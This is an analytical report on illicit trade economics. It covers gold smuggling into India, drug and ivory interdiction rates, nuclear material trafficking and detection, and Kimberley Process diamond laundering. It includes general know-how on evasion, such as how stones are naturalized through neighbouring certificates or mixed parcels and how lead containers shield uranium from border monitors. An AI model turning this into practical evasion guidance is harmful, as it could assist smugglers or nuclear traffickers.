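India's experience also helps separate the effect of the premium on smuggling from that of value density. Between the 2024 duty cut and the 2026 increase, the domestic price of gold roughly doubled, from about 71,500 to 151,000 rupees per ten grams. The international price averaged $2,860 an ounce in the first quarter of 2025 and $4,873 a year later, according to the World Gold Council analyst Chacko (2026). Smuggling stayed between 3 and 8 tonnes a quarter throughout. Yet from 2013 to 2019, when the duty was 10% and gold cost less than 33,000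 rupees per ten grams, smugglers brought in about 34 tonnes a quarter.

This comparison also bears on the doubt about risk pay. If couriers wanted a fixed sum per kilogram, smuggling should have risen and fallen with the rupees saved per kilogram. Those savings were at most about 300,000 rupees in 2013–19 and about 850,000 by early 2026. That is much more even after inflation, yet smuggling was several times lower in the later period. The percentage duty predicts the tonnage better than the duty in rupees, as expected if risk pay rises with the value of the goods.

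The tonnages are uncertain. Ashok Sonthalia, the finance chief of the jeweller Titan, told analysts in November 2026, "No one has a good, correct estimate." The World Gold Council's members mine gold and would like lower duties. But seizures, which customs officers count separately, moved the same way. *Gold seizures fall 76 per cent in two years* (Dey, 2026) reports official figures of 1,319 kg in the year to March 2024, 1,073 kg the next year and 316 kg the year after. *Gold Seizures Rise After Three Years Of Decline* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports 387 kg in the first half of 2026–27 alone.

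A second explanation for the fall, from India's revenue intelligence directorate, is that higher gold prices meant smugglers needed more capital for each kilogram and lost more with each seizure. In the condition, this effect cancels out because the gain from a successful trip grows by the same proportion. It could still matter to a small operator with limited capital, but it cannot be the main cause, because smuggling came back in 2026 while the domestic price was still nearly twice its mid-2024 level.

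The 2026 rebound probably overstates the effect of the duty. The World Gold Council's *India gold market update* (2026) lists other measures from the same spring, including delayed import licences for banks and restrictions on importing jewellery. These made lawful gold harder to get as well as more expensive. Business Standard found, using 13 years of data, that each percentage point of duty was associated with 3 more tonnes smuggled per quarter. At that rate, a nine-point rise would have added 27 tonnes, but smuggling rose by about 47.

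The gap could also mean that smuggling responds to a threshold. Fartode (2026), in *Gold smuggling explodes Post duty hike 150 kg seized since May 13*, reports that Indian officials consider smuggling largely under control at duties of around 9% or below, and more active at 15%. If smugglers break even at a 9% premium when officers seize about 1.5% of the gold, then f is about 7%, slightly above the 5% assumed earlier. If smugglers also keep the 3% sales tax they avoid, f would be nearer 11%.

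The World Gold Council suggests that smuggling stayed high in 2013–19, although the duty did not change, because smuggling networks are hard to undo once established. This is unlikely to be a general rule, since smuggling collapsed within three months of the 2024 duty cut. A simpler explanation is that a 10% duty still made smuggling profitable. The networks may well have survived the collapse, however, which would help to explain how quickly smuggling recovered in 2026.

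### Recovery rates across goods

If value density made goods harder to stop, officers should recover a smaller share of goods worth more per kilogram. Stanev and Fetter's comparison figures for other illegal markets allow a rough check. For drugs, they divided American seizures in 2000–2010 by seizures plus estimated consumption. For ivory, they compared seizures with the ivory from elephants poached in 2010–2012, at 6.7 kg per elephant. Their small-arms figure covers guns bought for smuggling from the United States to Mexico.

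| Pair | Denser good | Recovery rates | Does the denser good have the lower rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis and heroin | Heroin, by 10 times or more | 21–35% and 6–16% | Yes |
| Cocaine and heroin | Heroin, by up to 2.5 times | 24–43% and 6–16% | Yes |
| Cannabis and methamphetamine | Methamphetamine, by 10 times or so | 21–35% and 8–21% | Yes, narrowly |
| Cannabis and cocaine | Cocaine, by about 8 times | 21–35% and 24–43% | No |
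| Ivory and heroin | Heroin, by 10 times or more | 4–19% and 6–16% | No, about equal |
| Ivory and cocaine | Cocaine, by 8 times or more | 4–19% and 24–43% | No, the reverse |
| Small arms and heroin | Heroin, by about 100 times | 9–35% and 6–16% | Unclear |

The densities are approximate because the prices come from different years and places than the recovery rates. Their order is probably right, but value density predicts recovery rates poorly. Ivory fits worst, because it is bulky and worth less per kilogram than any of the drugs except perhaps cannabis, yet officers recover very little of it. Stanev and Fetter observe that police and customs are less effective in the countries that supply ivory, which would explain a low recovery rate whatever ivory was worth.

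The pairs that fit are not strong evidence for density either. Cocaine and heroin are both above the $10,000 threshold, where transport costs almost nothing relative to value, so the condition gives no reason for their rates to differ. Load size is a more likely cause. Cocaine often crosses the sea in loads of several tonnes, so one successful boarding removes a large share of the year's traffic. Traffickers can respond by shipping smaller loads. In Antwerp, the tonnage of cocaine seized fell in 2024 and 2025 while the number of seizures rose, which GI-TOC's police and judicial sources attribute to traffickers deliberately moving to loads under 100 kg. Wholesale prices fell over the same period, so the drop in tonnage seized did not mean that less cocaine was arriving.

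Interception rates for a single drug vary as much as rates for different goods. Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction*, a collection of extracts from official reports, quotes a 2009 United Nations estimate that Iran intercepted 20% of opiates while countries on the route from Central Asia to Russia intercepted 4–5%. It also quotes an American estimate that officers at ports of entry seized 2.98% of the cocaine heading for the United States in 2021 (35,000 kg out of 1,174,000 kg). That is about a tenth of Stanev and Fetter's cocaine rate, partly because it excludes seizures at sea and inland. Differences in purity add more error, since governments weigh seized cocaine as they find it but estimate production as if the drug were pure.

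Indian customs officers stopped about 0.8% of smuggled gold in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024 and 2025, based on customs seizures and the World Gold Council's tonnages, and ignoring the three-month difference between their reporting years. They stopped at most 0.8% in the middle of 2026, as smuggling recovered. Even if the 2023 tonnage were five times too high, that year's rate would be only about 4%. Gold is far denser than any of the drugs, so its low rate appears to support the density theory.

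The premium is a better explanation. At a premium m of 14%, smuggling loses money once the interdiction rate exceeds m/(1 + m), or about 12%. If a country seized 30% of smuggled gold, the smuggling would soon nearly stop. Cocaine smuggling survives a 30% rate because its premium is much larger. Recovery rates can therefore be observed only in trades that can withstand them, and a high rate may mean that smugglers have large margins, not that officers are close to stopping them.

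### Why enforcement can favour denser goods

Smugglers can also respond to enforcement by switching to a different good. In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal marijuana, proposed the "iron law of prohibition", which holds that the harder the police enforce a drug ban, the more potent the drugs become. The usual example is American Prohibition, when drinkers shifted much of their spending from beer to spirits. Spirits hold at least eight times as much alcohol per litre, so they take up less room in a truck.

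Tougher enforcement gives smugglers a reason to switch to drugs worth more per kilogram only if it adds a cost that depends on weight or volume. Suppose it adds $1,000 per kilogram to the cost of smuggling, through longer routes or extra pay for couriers. That is 45% of the value of a kilogram of cannabis but only about 3% of the value of a kilogram of heroin, so heroin becomes relatively cheaper to supply. If officers instead seize the same fraction of both drugs, smugglers lose the same share of each drug's value and have no reason to switch.

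The modern example is fentanyl, which is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin by weight, so one kilogram can replace about 50 kilograms of heroin. Traffickers are increasingly using fentanyls and other potent synthetic opioids as alternatives to heroin, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) (Dawan Africa, *UNODC warns global drug trade is rapidly evolving*). The agency thinks the shift could be permanent (Drink and Drugs News, *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC*). Its head, Monica Juma, told UN News (2026) that some of the new types of drugs on the market are "more potent or dangerous than before".

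Enforcement is only one possible cause of this shift. Heroin's transport cost is already below 1% of its value, so saving on transport cannot explain why traffickers would replace it with a drug worth more per kilogram. Enforcement would favour fentanyl if smaller parcels are less likely to be found, or if a courier's risk pay depends partly on bulk. But traffickers would have had reasons to switch even if border controls had stayed the same, because fentanyl is cheap to make and needs no poppy fields, and the Taliban's ban on opium growing has cut Afghan supply since 2022.

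Potency does not always rise under enforcement pressure. According to Filter's *DEA Annual Report* (2025), the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by the US Drug Enforcement Administration fell from 19.2% to 11.36% in a year. Dealers may dilute the powder after it crosses the border, in which case the smuggled product could be as strong as ever. In Europe, street cocaine went from 30–40% pure in 2021–24 to 70–80% in 2025–26, but GI-TOC attributes this to oversupply. One of its sources said that cocaine arrived too fast for dealers to cut it. The iron law of prohibition is better read as a tendency, strongest for bulky goods such as beer and cannabis.

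When a controlled good comes in several grades, as medicines and AI chips do, a smuggling cost per item or per kilogram should push smugglers toward the most valuable grade. Gold smugglers don't have this option because gold has no stronger version.

### What thieves take

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that American burglary and theft had risen since the 1950s partly because homes held more light, expensive goods and fewer people were home during the day. They compared household goods by price per pound. Refrigerators and washing machines were worth $1 to $3 a pound, and a car tape player about $30. Thieves took electronic goods far out of proportion to household spending on them. They also stole many cars, which are heavy but move under their own power, so weight matters only because it makes goods harder to remove.

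All of these goods were worth far less than $10,000 per kilogram. That fits the idea of a threshold, since value density makes the most difference when a person can barely carry enough to make the crime worthwhile. A person can easily carry enough jewellery or cash, so a higher value density makes less difference for those goods.

A thief's arithmetic also differs from a smuggler's because the thief does not pay for the goods. If a fence (a dealer in stolen goods) pays a share p of the lawful price, theft pays when

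(1 − s)p > c/v + f

If transport costs are negligible, other costs are 5% of the goods' value (f = 0.05) and a fence pays 30% of that value, a thief breaks even when police recover 83% of the goods. A smuggler who buys the same goods and resells them at a 10% premium breaks even when 4.5% are seized. Recovering stolen goods is therefore a weak deterrent unless police also catch the thief, and guarding the goods matters more.

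The fence's price depends on how easily someone can resell the goods. Ronald Clarke's *Hot Products*, a 1999 study for the British Home Office, introduced the older of the two checklists that Bowers and Johnson use. Clarke suggested that the checklist as a whole explains which goods thieves take, but that how many they take may depend mainly on how easy the goods are to sell. In the formula, if the fence offers only 5% of the lawful price, theft is unprofitable at any value per kilogram, even when police recover nothing.

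## Few legitimate buyers: weapon-usable uranium and plutonium

Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium are among the hardest valuable goods to resell. Private possession is a crime and there is no lawful trade to hide a sale in, so a thief usually has to offer the material to strangers, any of whom may be an informer or a police officer.

A seller of weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is more likely to be reported with each stranger he approaches. If one stranger in five would report the offer, a seller who approaches five has a 33% chance that none of them reports it, and one who approaches ten has an 11% chance. A diamond smuggler may need to approach only one trader, whom he already knows.

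Known thieves struggled to find buyers. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) reviewed 18 thefts, losses and seizures linked to the former Soviet Union between 1991 and 2001. Most of the early thieves were employees who acted alone because they needed money, and the middlemen they used were often no better at finding customers. In 2000 Russian authorities detained a man trying to sell 3.7 kg of enriched uranium in Elektrostal, a town near Moscow with a nuclear fuel plant. A Russian official thought the thief might have taken it in the mid-1990s and spent years looking for a buyer.

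The mechanism also requires a law against possession. Bulgaria had no such law in 1999, when its border guards caught a driver with highly enriched uranium. According to *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (Smith 2021), the court could convict him only of a customs violation, and he went free with time served.

### What the IAEA database counts

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, set up in 1995, collects reports that governments submit voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the database held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025. The IAEA considers 359 of them confirmed or likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 3,147 unlikely to be. It could not determine the intent behind the other 1,120. The 359 include scams in which nobody had any nuclear material.

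The yearly totals of reported incidents are a poor guide to smuggling. Governments reported 147 incidents for 2024 and 236 for 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The IAEA judged that just three of the 2024 incidents were likely related to trafficking or malicious use (IAEA 2025), compared with six of 168 in 2023 (IAEA 2024).

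Weapon-usable material accounts for about 1% of these reports. Of the 3,497 incidents recorded to the end of 2018, 33 involved highly enriched uranium and four involved plutonium (IAEA, 2019). The plutonium count excludes smoke detectors and neutron sources, which can contain small amounts of it. The IAEA linked 285 of all the incidents to trafficking or malicious use, including only 14 of these 37.

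Most thefts involve radioactive sources from industry and medicine, such as devices used to inspect metal for flaws. The database has 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. Almost 55% of them, about 400, took place during authorised transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases, though some of it may have been found without anyone telling the IAEA. The agency reports a high recovery rate for the three most dangerous of its five categories of source, but most cases in the other two have no follow-up report.

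Thieves who take radioactive material often want its container, the scrap metal or the vehicle carrying it. In December 2013, gunmen in Mexico stole a truck carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital radiotherapy machine. Smith thinks they probably wanted only the truck. Searchers found the source in a field about a week later, out of its shielding.

Industrial sources have thousands of lawful owners and weapon-usable material has very few, so the difference in thefts fits the idea that legitimate buyers make a good harder to control. This is weak evidence, though, because sources are also shipped far more often. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year worldwide. The presence of buyers also wouldn't explain a theft in which the thief took a truck without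 knowing what it carried.

### How police caught the sellers

The largest known seizure of plutonium came from a sting. In the summer of 1994 German undercover officers posed as customers, and in July they obtained a quarter-gram sample. On August 10 police at Munich airport seized 363 grams of plutonium, mixed with uranium oxide. That is about 98% of the plutonium in the 21 seizures that Stanev and Fetter analysed. Critics in Germany accused the intelligence service of having drawn the plutonium into the country by offering to buy it, and parliament held an inquiry. Such a sting can cause a theft as well as stop one, and seizing material that was stolen because of the sting would raise the interdiction rate without making anyone safer.

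Georgia has made several such arrests. In 2006 its police caught a group selling 79.5 grams of uranium enriched to 89%, and in 2010 they seized about 18 grams from smugglers who came from Armenia and reportedly claimed to have more. In both cases the buyer was an undercover officer. Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Georgian authorities also detained two people who were trying to buy $3 million worth of uranium and another radioactive isotope. The man they arrested that October over the $700,000 sale was offering uranium-238, which ordinarily can't be used on its own in a bomb.

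The best-documented case, which the Center for Public Integrity reconstructed from court papers and interviews, comes from Moldova. On June 27, 2011, a lawyer confirmed at a bank in Chisinau, the capital, that his buyer had deposited more than $330,000. Later that day he delivered a lead-lined cylinder containing about four grams of highly enriched uranium, supposedly the first of several shipments. The buyer was working with the police, who were also monitoring the smuggling group's communications. The lawyer received a five-year sentence, but officers never reached the supplier. The man they describe as the group's leader reportedly fled to Russia.

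Accounts of the asking price differ by a factor of ten. A Moldovan court found that the group wanted about $36 million for one kilogram. In *Beyond Crises*, a history of nuclear security failures, Bunn reports an offer of nine kilograms for $31 million, or about $3.4 million per kilogram. These prices are 7 to 77 times the average value density of rough diamonds.

Potter and Sokova write that the buyers in most of the 1992–95 cases were undercover police or intelligence agents, but their own list confirms this for only three of the ten. The table groups all 18 of their cases by how they came to light, using the Center for Public Integrity's account for the Paris case.

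| How the case came to light | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover officers posed as buyers | Landshut and Munich 1994, Moscow 1995 | 3 |
| Arrest during an attempted sale, buyer not described | St Petersburg 1994, Kara-Balta 1999, Elektrostal 2000 | 3 |
| Somebody informed the authorities | Sevmorput shipyard 1994, Prague 1994, Paris 2001 | 3 |
| Police were investigating something else | Podolsk 1992, Tengen 1994 | 2 |
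| Officials found material missing | Andreyeva Guba 1993, Sukhumi 1997 | 2 |
| Arrest, circumstances not described | Batumi 2000, Tbilisi 2000 | 2 |
| Security services stopped a plot inside a facility | Chelyabinsk 1998 | 1 |
| Customs search | Rousse 1999 | 1 |
| Discovery in a bank vault | Vilnius 1993 | 1 |

Trying to sell the material exposed the thieves in about eight of the 18 cases, counting Paris and the Sevmorput shipyard. At Sevmorput, a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a customer, and the co-worker went to the authorities. At least six cases since 1992 were stings, including the Georgian and Moldovan operations. In several of the others, detection depended on luck.

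Some entries may not be real. Potter and Sokova report that Russian analysts suspect officials invented or altered the St Petersburg case, which had no reported prosecutions. Other researchers suspect that the local security service made up the 18.5 kg Chelyabinsk plot to impress its headquarters. The totals for recovered material also differ between sources. For 1993–2001, the IAEA's list added up to 8.73 kg, while a Stanford University database listed more than 40 kg.

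### Why border detectors catch so little uranium

Governments have installed radiation monitors at many border crossings, but weapon-usable uranium is hard to detect because it is only weakly radioactive. A gram of uranium-235 undergoes about 80,000 radioactive decays a second. A gram of the cobalt-60 stolen in Mexico underwent about 1.6 trillion, or 20 million times as many. Plutonium is easier to detect than uranium because it also gives off neutrons. Smith notes that the smugglers in the Bulgarian, French and Moldovan cases all carried their uranium in lead containers, which absorb radiation.

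Radiation monitors mostly find material that nobody is hiding. According to the IAEA, reports of contaminated scrap, abandoned sources and similar discoveries rose between 2003 and 2005, while governments and scrap dealers were installing more monitors. In 2006 German authorities found highly enriched uranium this way, on a piece of tube in scrap metal entering a steel mill.

In 1999, a Bulgarian border guard searched a smuggler's car because the driver behaved suspiciously. Bunn's list of cases that governments confirmed to the IAEA includes another border arrest, in 2003 at Sadahlo in Georgia, of a man carrying about 170 grams, but it does not give the reason for the search. Detectors may also have deterred other smugglers or pushed them to remote crossings, but neither effect would appear in seizure records.

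### Guards, accounts and laboratories

If border controls stop little of the material, it has to be protected where it is stored. Its value did not always lead its holders to protect it. According to Bunn, the US Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for private companies in the 1950s and 1960s because it assumed that they would protect such a valuable product. Official reports from that period include a photograph of 48 kg of highly enriched uranium unguarded at an airport. A plutonium plant in New York State had one guard during the day and none at night.

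The commission confused the company's loss with the public's. A firm that loses a kilogram loses what the kilogram is worth, while the damage from a bomb would fall on everyone else. This limits the argument that owners guard dense, costly goods better, because they guard them in proportion to what they would lose unless a regulator makes them do more. American rules began in 1970 and became much stricter after the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics. By the time Bunn wrote, the Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security.

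Russia had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some plants stopped paying their guards and scientists. An American official told the Center for Public Integrity that the sites lacked seals, badge systems and any computerised record of their stocks. The United States has since spent about $4 billion helping Russia tighten control. Tighter control could explain the decline in large seizures even if the shortage of buyers had no effect.

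Material accounting is meant to reveal thefts that guards miss. An operator takes the opening stock, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with a physical count. Every measurement has an error, so the two figures rarely match. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1%, a missing 10 kg could be an error or a theft, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a first weapon.

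The American plutonium balance has a gap of about 2,400 kg, or 2.1% of all the plutonium the country made or acquired. The first official account, in 1996, put the gap at 2,800 kg, and a later account of highly enriched uranium left 3,200 kg unexplained. Bunn thinks it very likely that nobody stole any of this, but the early records were so poor that no one will ever be certain. Russian regulators had the same difficulty in 2001, when they reported a "loss of nuclear material" of the highest consequence. One facility had received an amount that did not match the sender's shipping document. Potter and Sokova note that a theft in transit, a forged document or a bookkeeping error could each explain the mismatch.

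Nuclear forensics, the laboratory analysis of seized material, can connect cases that the accounts missed. Analysts measure the proportions of different isotopes, which depend on how a plant enriched the uranium and whether a reactor had used it. They can also work out when a plant last purified it. Uranium-235 decays very slowly into protactinium-231, and purification removes the protactinium, so the amount present shows how much time has passed. For recent material the relation is simple:

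protactinium-231 atoms ÷ uranium-235 atoms ≈ 9.85 × 10⁻¹⁰ × age in years

Six years after purification, there are about six protactinium atoms for every billion atoms of uranium-235. Measuring so little protactinium requires very sensitive instruments, but the measurement can date a sample to within months.

Three seizures over twelve years turned out to be closely related.

| | Rousse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 | Chisinau, 2011 |
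|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 g | 0.47 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Last purified | October 1993 (± 50 days) | November 1994 (± 100 days) | December 1992 (± 1 year) |

Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so the large amount in these samples means the uranium came from used reactor fuel. The Bulgarian, French and Moldovan samples were all in sealed glass ampoules, inside lead containers lined with yellow paraffin wax. Smith concludes that they had a similar origin and suggests that their different dates may reflect different production batches. Stanev and Fetter's capture-recapture estimate of the number of stolen items counted only the Bulgarian and French samples as a pair. If the Moldovan sample is a second match, the estimate falls by about a third.

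Forensic analysis has not led investigators to the source. American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the evidence pointed to Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the Urals, but Smith calls the evidence on the exact source inconclusive. Russia has not acknowledged that anything is missing and has not answered requests for information. Uranium is therefore highly traceable only when the producing country is willing to compare the sample with its records.

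### Thefts and sales that nobody notices

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the lack of buyers has nearly stopped the trade. Potter and Sokova found no clear evidence of a developed black market, and Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material involved grams. The IAEA dates the last seizure of a kilogram or more to 1994, although the cases confirmed to its database include 1.7 kg seized in Moscow in June 1995.

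This reading assumes that someone would notice a theft, which past cases give little reason to expect. Officials discovered a loss by finding material missing in only two of Potter and Sokova's 18 cases. One was at an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia, where fighting kept inspectors away for years. When they arrived in 1997, up to 2 kg of highly enriched uranium was gone. Georgia did not report the loss to the IAEA, and nobody has publicly accounted for the material. An employee at Podolsk, near Moscow, took 1.5 kg over five months in 1992, and police caught him during an unrelated investigation.

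If sites rarely notice thefts, the police learn about them mainly when a seller makes a mistake. A thief who already has a buyer would leave no record. Potter and Sokova raise the possibility of an "invisible" market behind the amateurish one police see, and the IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded. In 2005 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for American intelligence agencies, thought it highly unlikely that Russia had recovered everything thieves had reportedly taken. Stanev and Fetter's estimate of 90 to 250 kg at large may be too low because it is based on thieves who were caught.

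Completed sales of plutonium do happen, at least in tiny amounts. The US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026) describes a man whose business sold samples of the chemical elements. InternetUA's *Американець купував плутоній у росії та продавав його через інтернет десяткам клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says he sold plutonium from an old Soviet smoke detector to 67 customers in four countries between December 2020 and March 2025, at about $500 a sample. He advertised on his own website and on a public marketplace.

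The case shows that an illegal seller can trade openly for more than four years when his customers are collectors and not undercover officers. Collectors who believe a purchase is harmless behave much like legitimate buyers, as do buyers of fake medicine. The quantities were useless for a weapon, so the case does not show that anyone could sell a kilogram the same way.

Thieves are least likely to be caught selling the material when the buyer is a government. In the mid-1960s, the accounts of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation in Apollo, Pennsylvania, suggested that hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium were missing. Bunn judges that senior managers probably stole a large amount and provided it to Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for sure. If they took even 200 kg, they stole ten times the total of all 21 seizures in Stanev and Fetter's list. The managers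 would not have needed to show samples to strangers or rely on brokers, the steps at which police caught most of the known sellers.

Israel's alleged supplier worked under almost no security rules. A similar theft would be harder today, but still possible in some places. In 2007 two armed teams attacked the Pelindaba site in South Africa, which stores hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One team got through an electrified fence, disabled intrusion detectors and shot a worker in the emergency control centre, then left without the site's security forces engaging it.

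## Many legitimate buyers: rough diamonds

A smuggler with a rough diamond can choose among dealers, while a thief with stolen uranium struggles to find a buyer who isn't a police officer. *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (Beevor, 2024) quotes a former United Nations investigator who could find hundreds of dealers looking for stones in Bouar, in the west of the Central African Republic. These dealers feed a very large lawful trade. India polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough stones in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026).

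### From the miner to the cutter

Central African miners dig diamonds by hand from river sand and clay, and a team can work for weeks or months without finding one. A pre-financier therefore pays for their food and tools in advance. The pre-financier may be a local trader or a buying house, a licensed firm that collects stones for export. Nobody near the mine has the cash to buy a large stone, so the miners rely on the pre-financier to sell it and share the proceeds.

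The buying house takes its stones to the capital, Bangui, where officials inspect the parcel, seal it in a tamper-proof container and issue a Kimberley Process certificate. The certificate gives the origin, weight and value of the whole parcel, which may hold hundreds of stones.

A Kimberley Process certificate covers only one transaction. A trader in Dubai who imports a parcel of rough diamonds doesn't have to pass its certificate on when he sells the stones to a dealer in Antwerp. He usually sorts the stones by size, colour and clarity, because jewellers want particular types, and stones from several countries end up together. The Dubai authorities then issue a new certificate for the new parcel, giving its origin as "mixed". That certificate need not name the countries, according to IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, a critique from a Belgian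 research institute and other members of the scheme's civil society coalition.

The parcel then goes to a cutter, most often in India. The Kimberley Process applies only to rough diamonds, so a polished stone can cross borders without a certificate.

### Where smuggled stones join lawful trade

A buyer can add smuggled stones to a lawful parcel before officials seal it. From 2019 the Kimberley Process team that monitored Central African exports used photographs to check parcels for the "footprint" of a region, the mix of sizes, colours and clarity that its mines normally produce. A former member of the team told Beevor that the pictures were often too poor to judge by and arrived months late, after traders had dispersed the stones. Smugglers may also have learned to assemble parcels with the expected footprint.

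More often, smugglers carry the stones into a neighbouring country. Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Republic of Congo all mine diamonds, so a smuggler can present Central African stones as local ones and obtain a genuine certificate. National Jeweler, a trade magazine, writes that such stones "get 'naturalized'". In one case, Belgian authorities seized diamonds in Antwerp that had come through Dubai with a certificate from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Investigators believed that associates of Badica, a large Central African buying house, had bought them in rebel territory. The UN sanctioned Badica and its Belgian sister company in 2015. Former UN investigators told Beevor that other firms had also bought from armed groups, but only this case had enough proof.

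Smugglers can also skip the neighbour's certificate and take the stones straight to a trading hub, typically Dubai, where a dealer adds them to a mixed parcel. Nobody effectively oversees how dealers make up these parcels, and the certificates for the lawful stones stay behind, so there is no record to check the number of stones against. Finally, smugglers can have a stone cut, after which it needs no papers.

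The scheme can sometimes detect laundering from national totals, much as a nuclear plant uses material accounts to detect losses. In 2004 it suspended the Republic of Congo, which was regularly issuing certificates for stones smuggled from its neighbours and exporting far more diamonds than its mines could plausibly produce. National totals can reveal a large discrepancy in a small country's trade, but a few thousand extra carats passing through Dubai would not stand out.

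### The Central African embargo

In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka seized Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Kimberley Process suspended the country's rough diamond exports on 23 May 2013 and lifted the last restrictions on 15 November 2024, according to Financial Afrik (2024). In between, it allowed five districts in the south-west to resume exports in July 2015 and three more in September 2016, provided they were under government control and free of rebel interference.

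Little of the trade returned to legal channels. Legal exports were 11,526 carats in 2018, or 3% of the 365,917 carats exported in 2012, according to a diagnostic study funded by USAID, the American aid agency. The US Geological Survey estimated national production at 330,000 carats in 2017. If production was similar in 2018, smugglers took out about 318,000 carats, which weigh only 64 kg.

The embargo alone cannot explain this. Of the 330,000 carats, 164,000 came from the zones that were allowed to export, so legal exports were about 7% of what those zones produced. Exports rose to 118,044 carats in 2022, less than a third of the 2012 figure.

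A civil society expert told Beevor that smugglers had taken only 10–20% of the country's diamonds before 2013. The share was up to 95% during the embargo, according to the IPIS report on it, as summarised in the trade journal Rough & Polished (*Failed embargo, new crises*, 2025). The stones were as small, as anonymous and as easy to sell abroad after 2013 as before. The three proposed predictors help explain why smuggling was possible but cannot explain why it grew so much.

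The number of legitimate buyers for diamonds from the Central African Republic fell to zero in law in 2013 but barely changed in practice, because few buyers could tell these stones from Cameroonian ones. Banning part of a trade reduces the number of willing buyers only if they can recognise the banned part. The ban on private possession of weapon-usable uranium avoids this problem because it covers all such material, wherever it was made.

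USAID and IPIS largely agree on why smuggling displaced legal exports. Buying houses work on thin margins and need a lot of cash. Until 2019, their parcels sometimes waited one to three months for foreign monitors to approve them, and the firms could not use the money tied up in them to buy more stones. Many firms therefore declared only part of what they bought.

Violence in the west had also driven many Muslim traders, who had financed much of the mining there, into Cameroon, where they kept buying. Some of the richest mining areas are minutes from a border but several hours or days from Bangui, where exporters had to sell legally. Smugglers also paid miners more than licensed buyers did, partly because, unlike the licensed buyers, they had not spent months supporting the miners.

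Corruption and impunity made smuggling low-risk. USAID's *Diamond Smuggling Diagnostic Presentation* (2021) reports that smugglers include elites who can avoid checks at Bangui airport and the land borders. In a 2021 case, Portuguese peacekeepers reportedly carried diamonds, gold and drugs to Lisbon on military aircraft that nobody searched. USAID found that no smuggler had faced consequences in recent years. Before the crisis, airport agents had arrested at least some smugglers, partly because the agents earned money from seizures.

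Licensed traders often did the smuggling themselves. The country had about 250 in 2023, most of whom recorded hardly any transactions. According to the former UN investigator, most illicit sellers sold 10–20% of their stones through the official office in Bangui and the rest across the border. IPIS suspects that small legal exports served to justify businesses that traded mainly off the books.

The embargo may even have made smuggling more profitable. Traders paid miners less for Central African stones because of the risk, but a laundered stone could sell abroad at the ordinary price. A smuggler who buys at 20% below that price and resells at the full price earns 25% on what he paid, equivalent to a price premium of 25% in the earlier smuggling condition. If his other costs are 5% of what he paid, he breaks even when officers seize 16% of the stones. The actual seizure rate was probably far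 lower, since IPIS and its co-authors report that the scheme stopped only a handful of shipments from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, the only two countries whose diamonds it has formally treated as conflict diamonds.

The embargo was meant to cut off money for rebels, and smuggling is only an indirect measure of that. Rebel income from diamonds did decline, but IPIS attributes this largely to miners switching to gold, which had no embargo, and to a 2021 counteroffensive in which the Russian mercenary company Wagner helped the army. The embargo sped up the move to gold, but armed groups followed the miners and profited from gold instead. They also charge everyone who passes their roadblocks, and a mining expert told Beevor that it makes no difference whether people are carrying "gold or diamonds or bananas".

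### The evidence that certification works

Supporters of the Kimberley Process say it cut conflict diamonds from 4% of the lawful trade to 1%. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that rebels or their allies use to pay for a war against a legitimate government. Beevor notes that rebels today depend less on diamonds than those of the 1990s did, and that some observers give the scheme part of the credit. The scheme also gave governments a reason to police their own trade, because being suspended from it costs them export revenue.

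Much of the fall would have happened without the scheme. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme began in January 2003, and Liberia's ended later in 2003. After the wars, the same mines produced lawful diamonds instead of conflict diamonds. Some campaigners also disputed the 4% estimate, putting the original share at about 15%.

A global percentage is a poor test of enforcement because it can stay low even when the scheme fails completely in one country. The 318,000 carats that smugglers took out of the Central African Republic would be only 0.3% of what India imported in 2025. Even if armed groups had profited from every one of those stones, the scheme's best-known statistic, that conflict diamonds make up under 1% of world trade, could still be true.

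The definition also keeps the percentage low. Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields in 2008, killing at least 107 people, according to Human Rights Watch, but the stones were not conflict diamonds because the killers worked for the government. The scheme has not classed any diamonds as such since the Central African embargo ended. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that members meeting in New Delhi in December 2026 again failed to agree on a broader definition.

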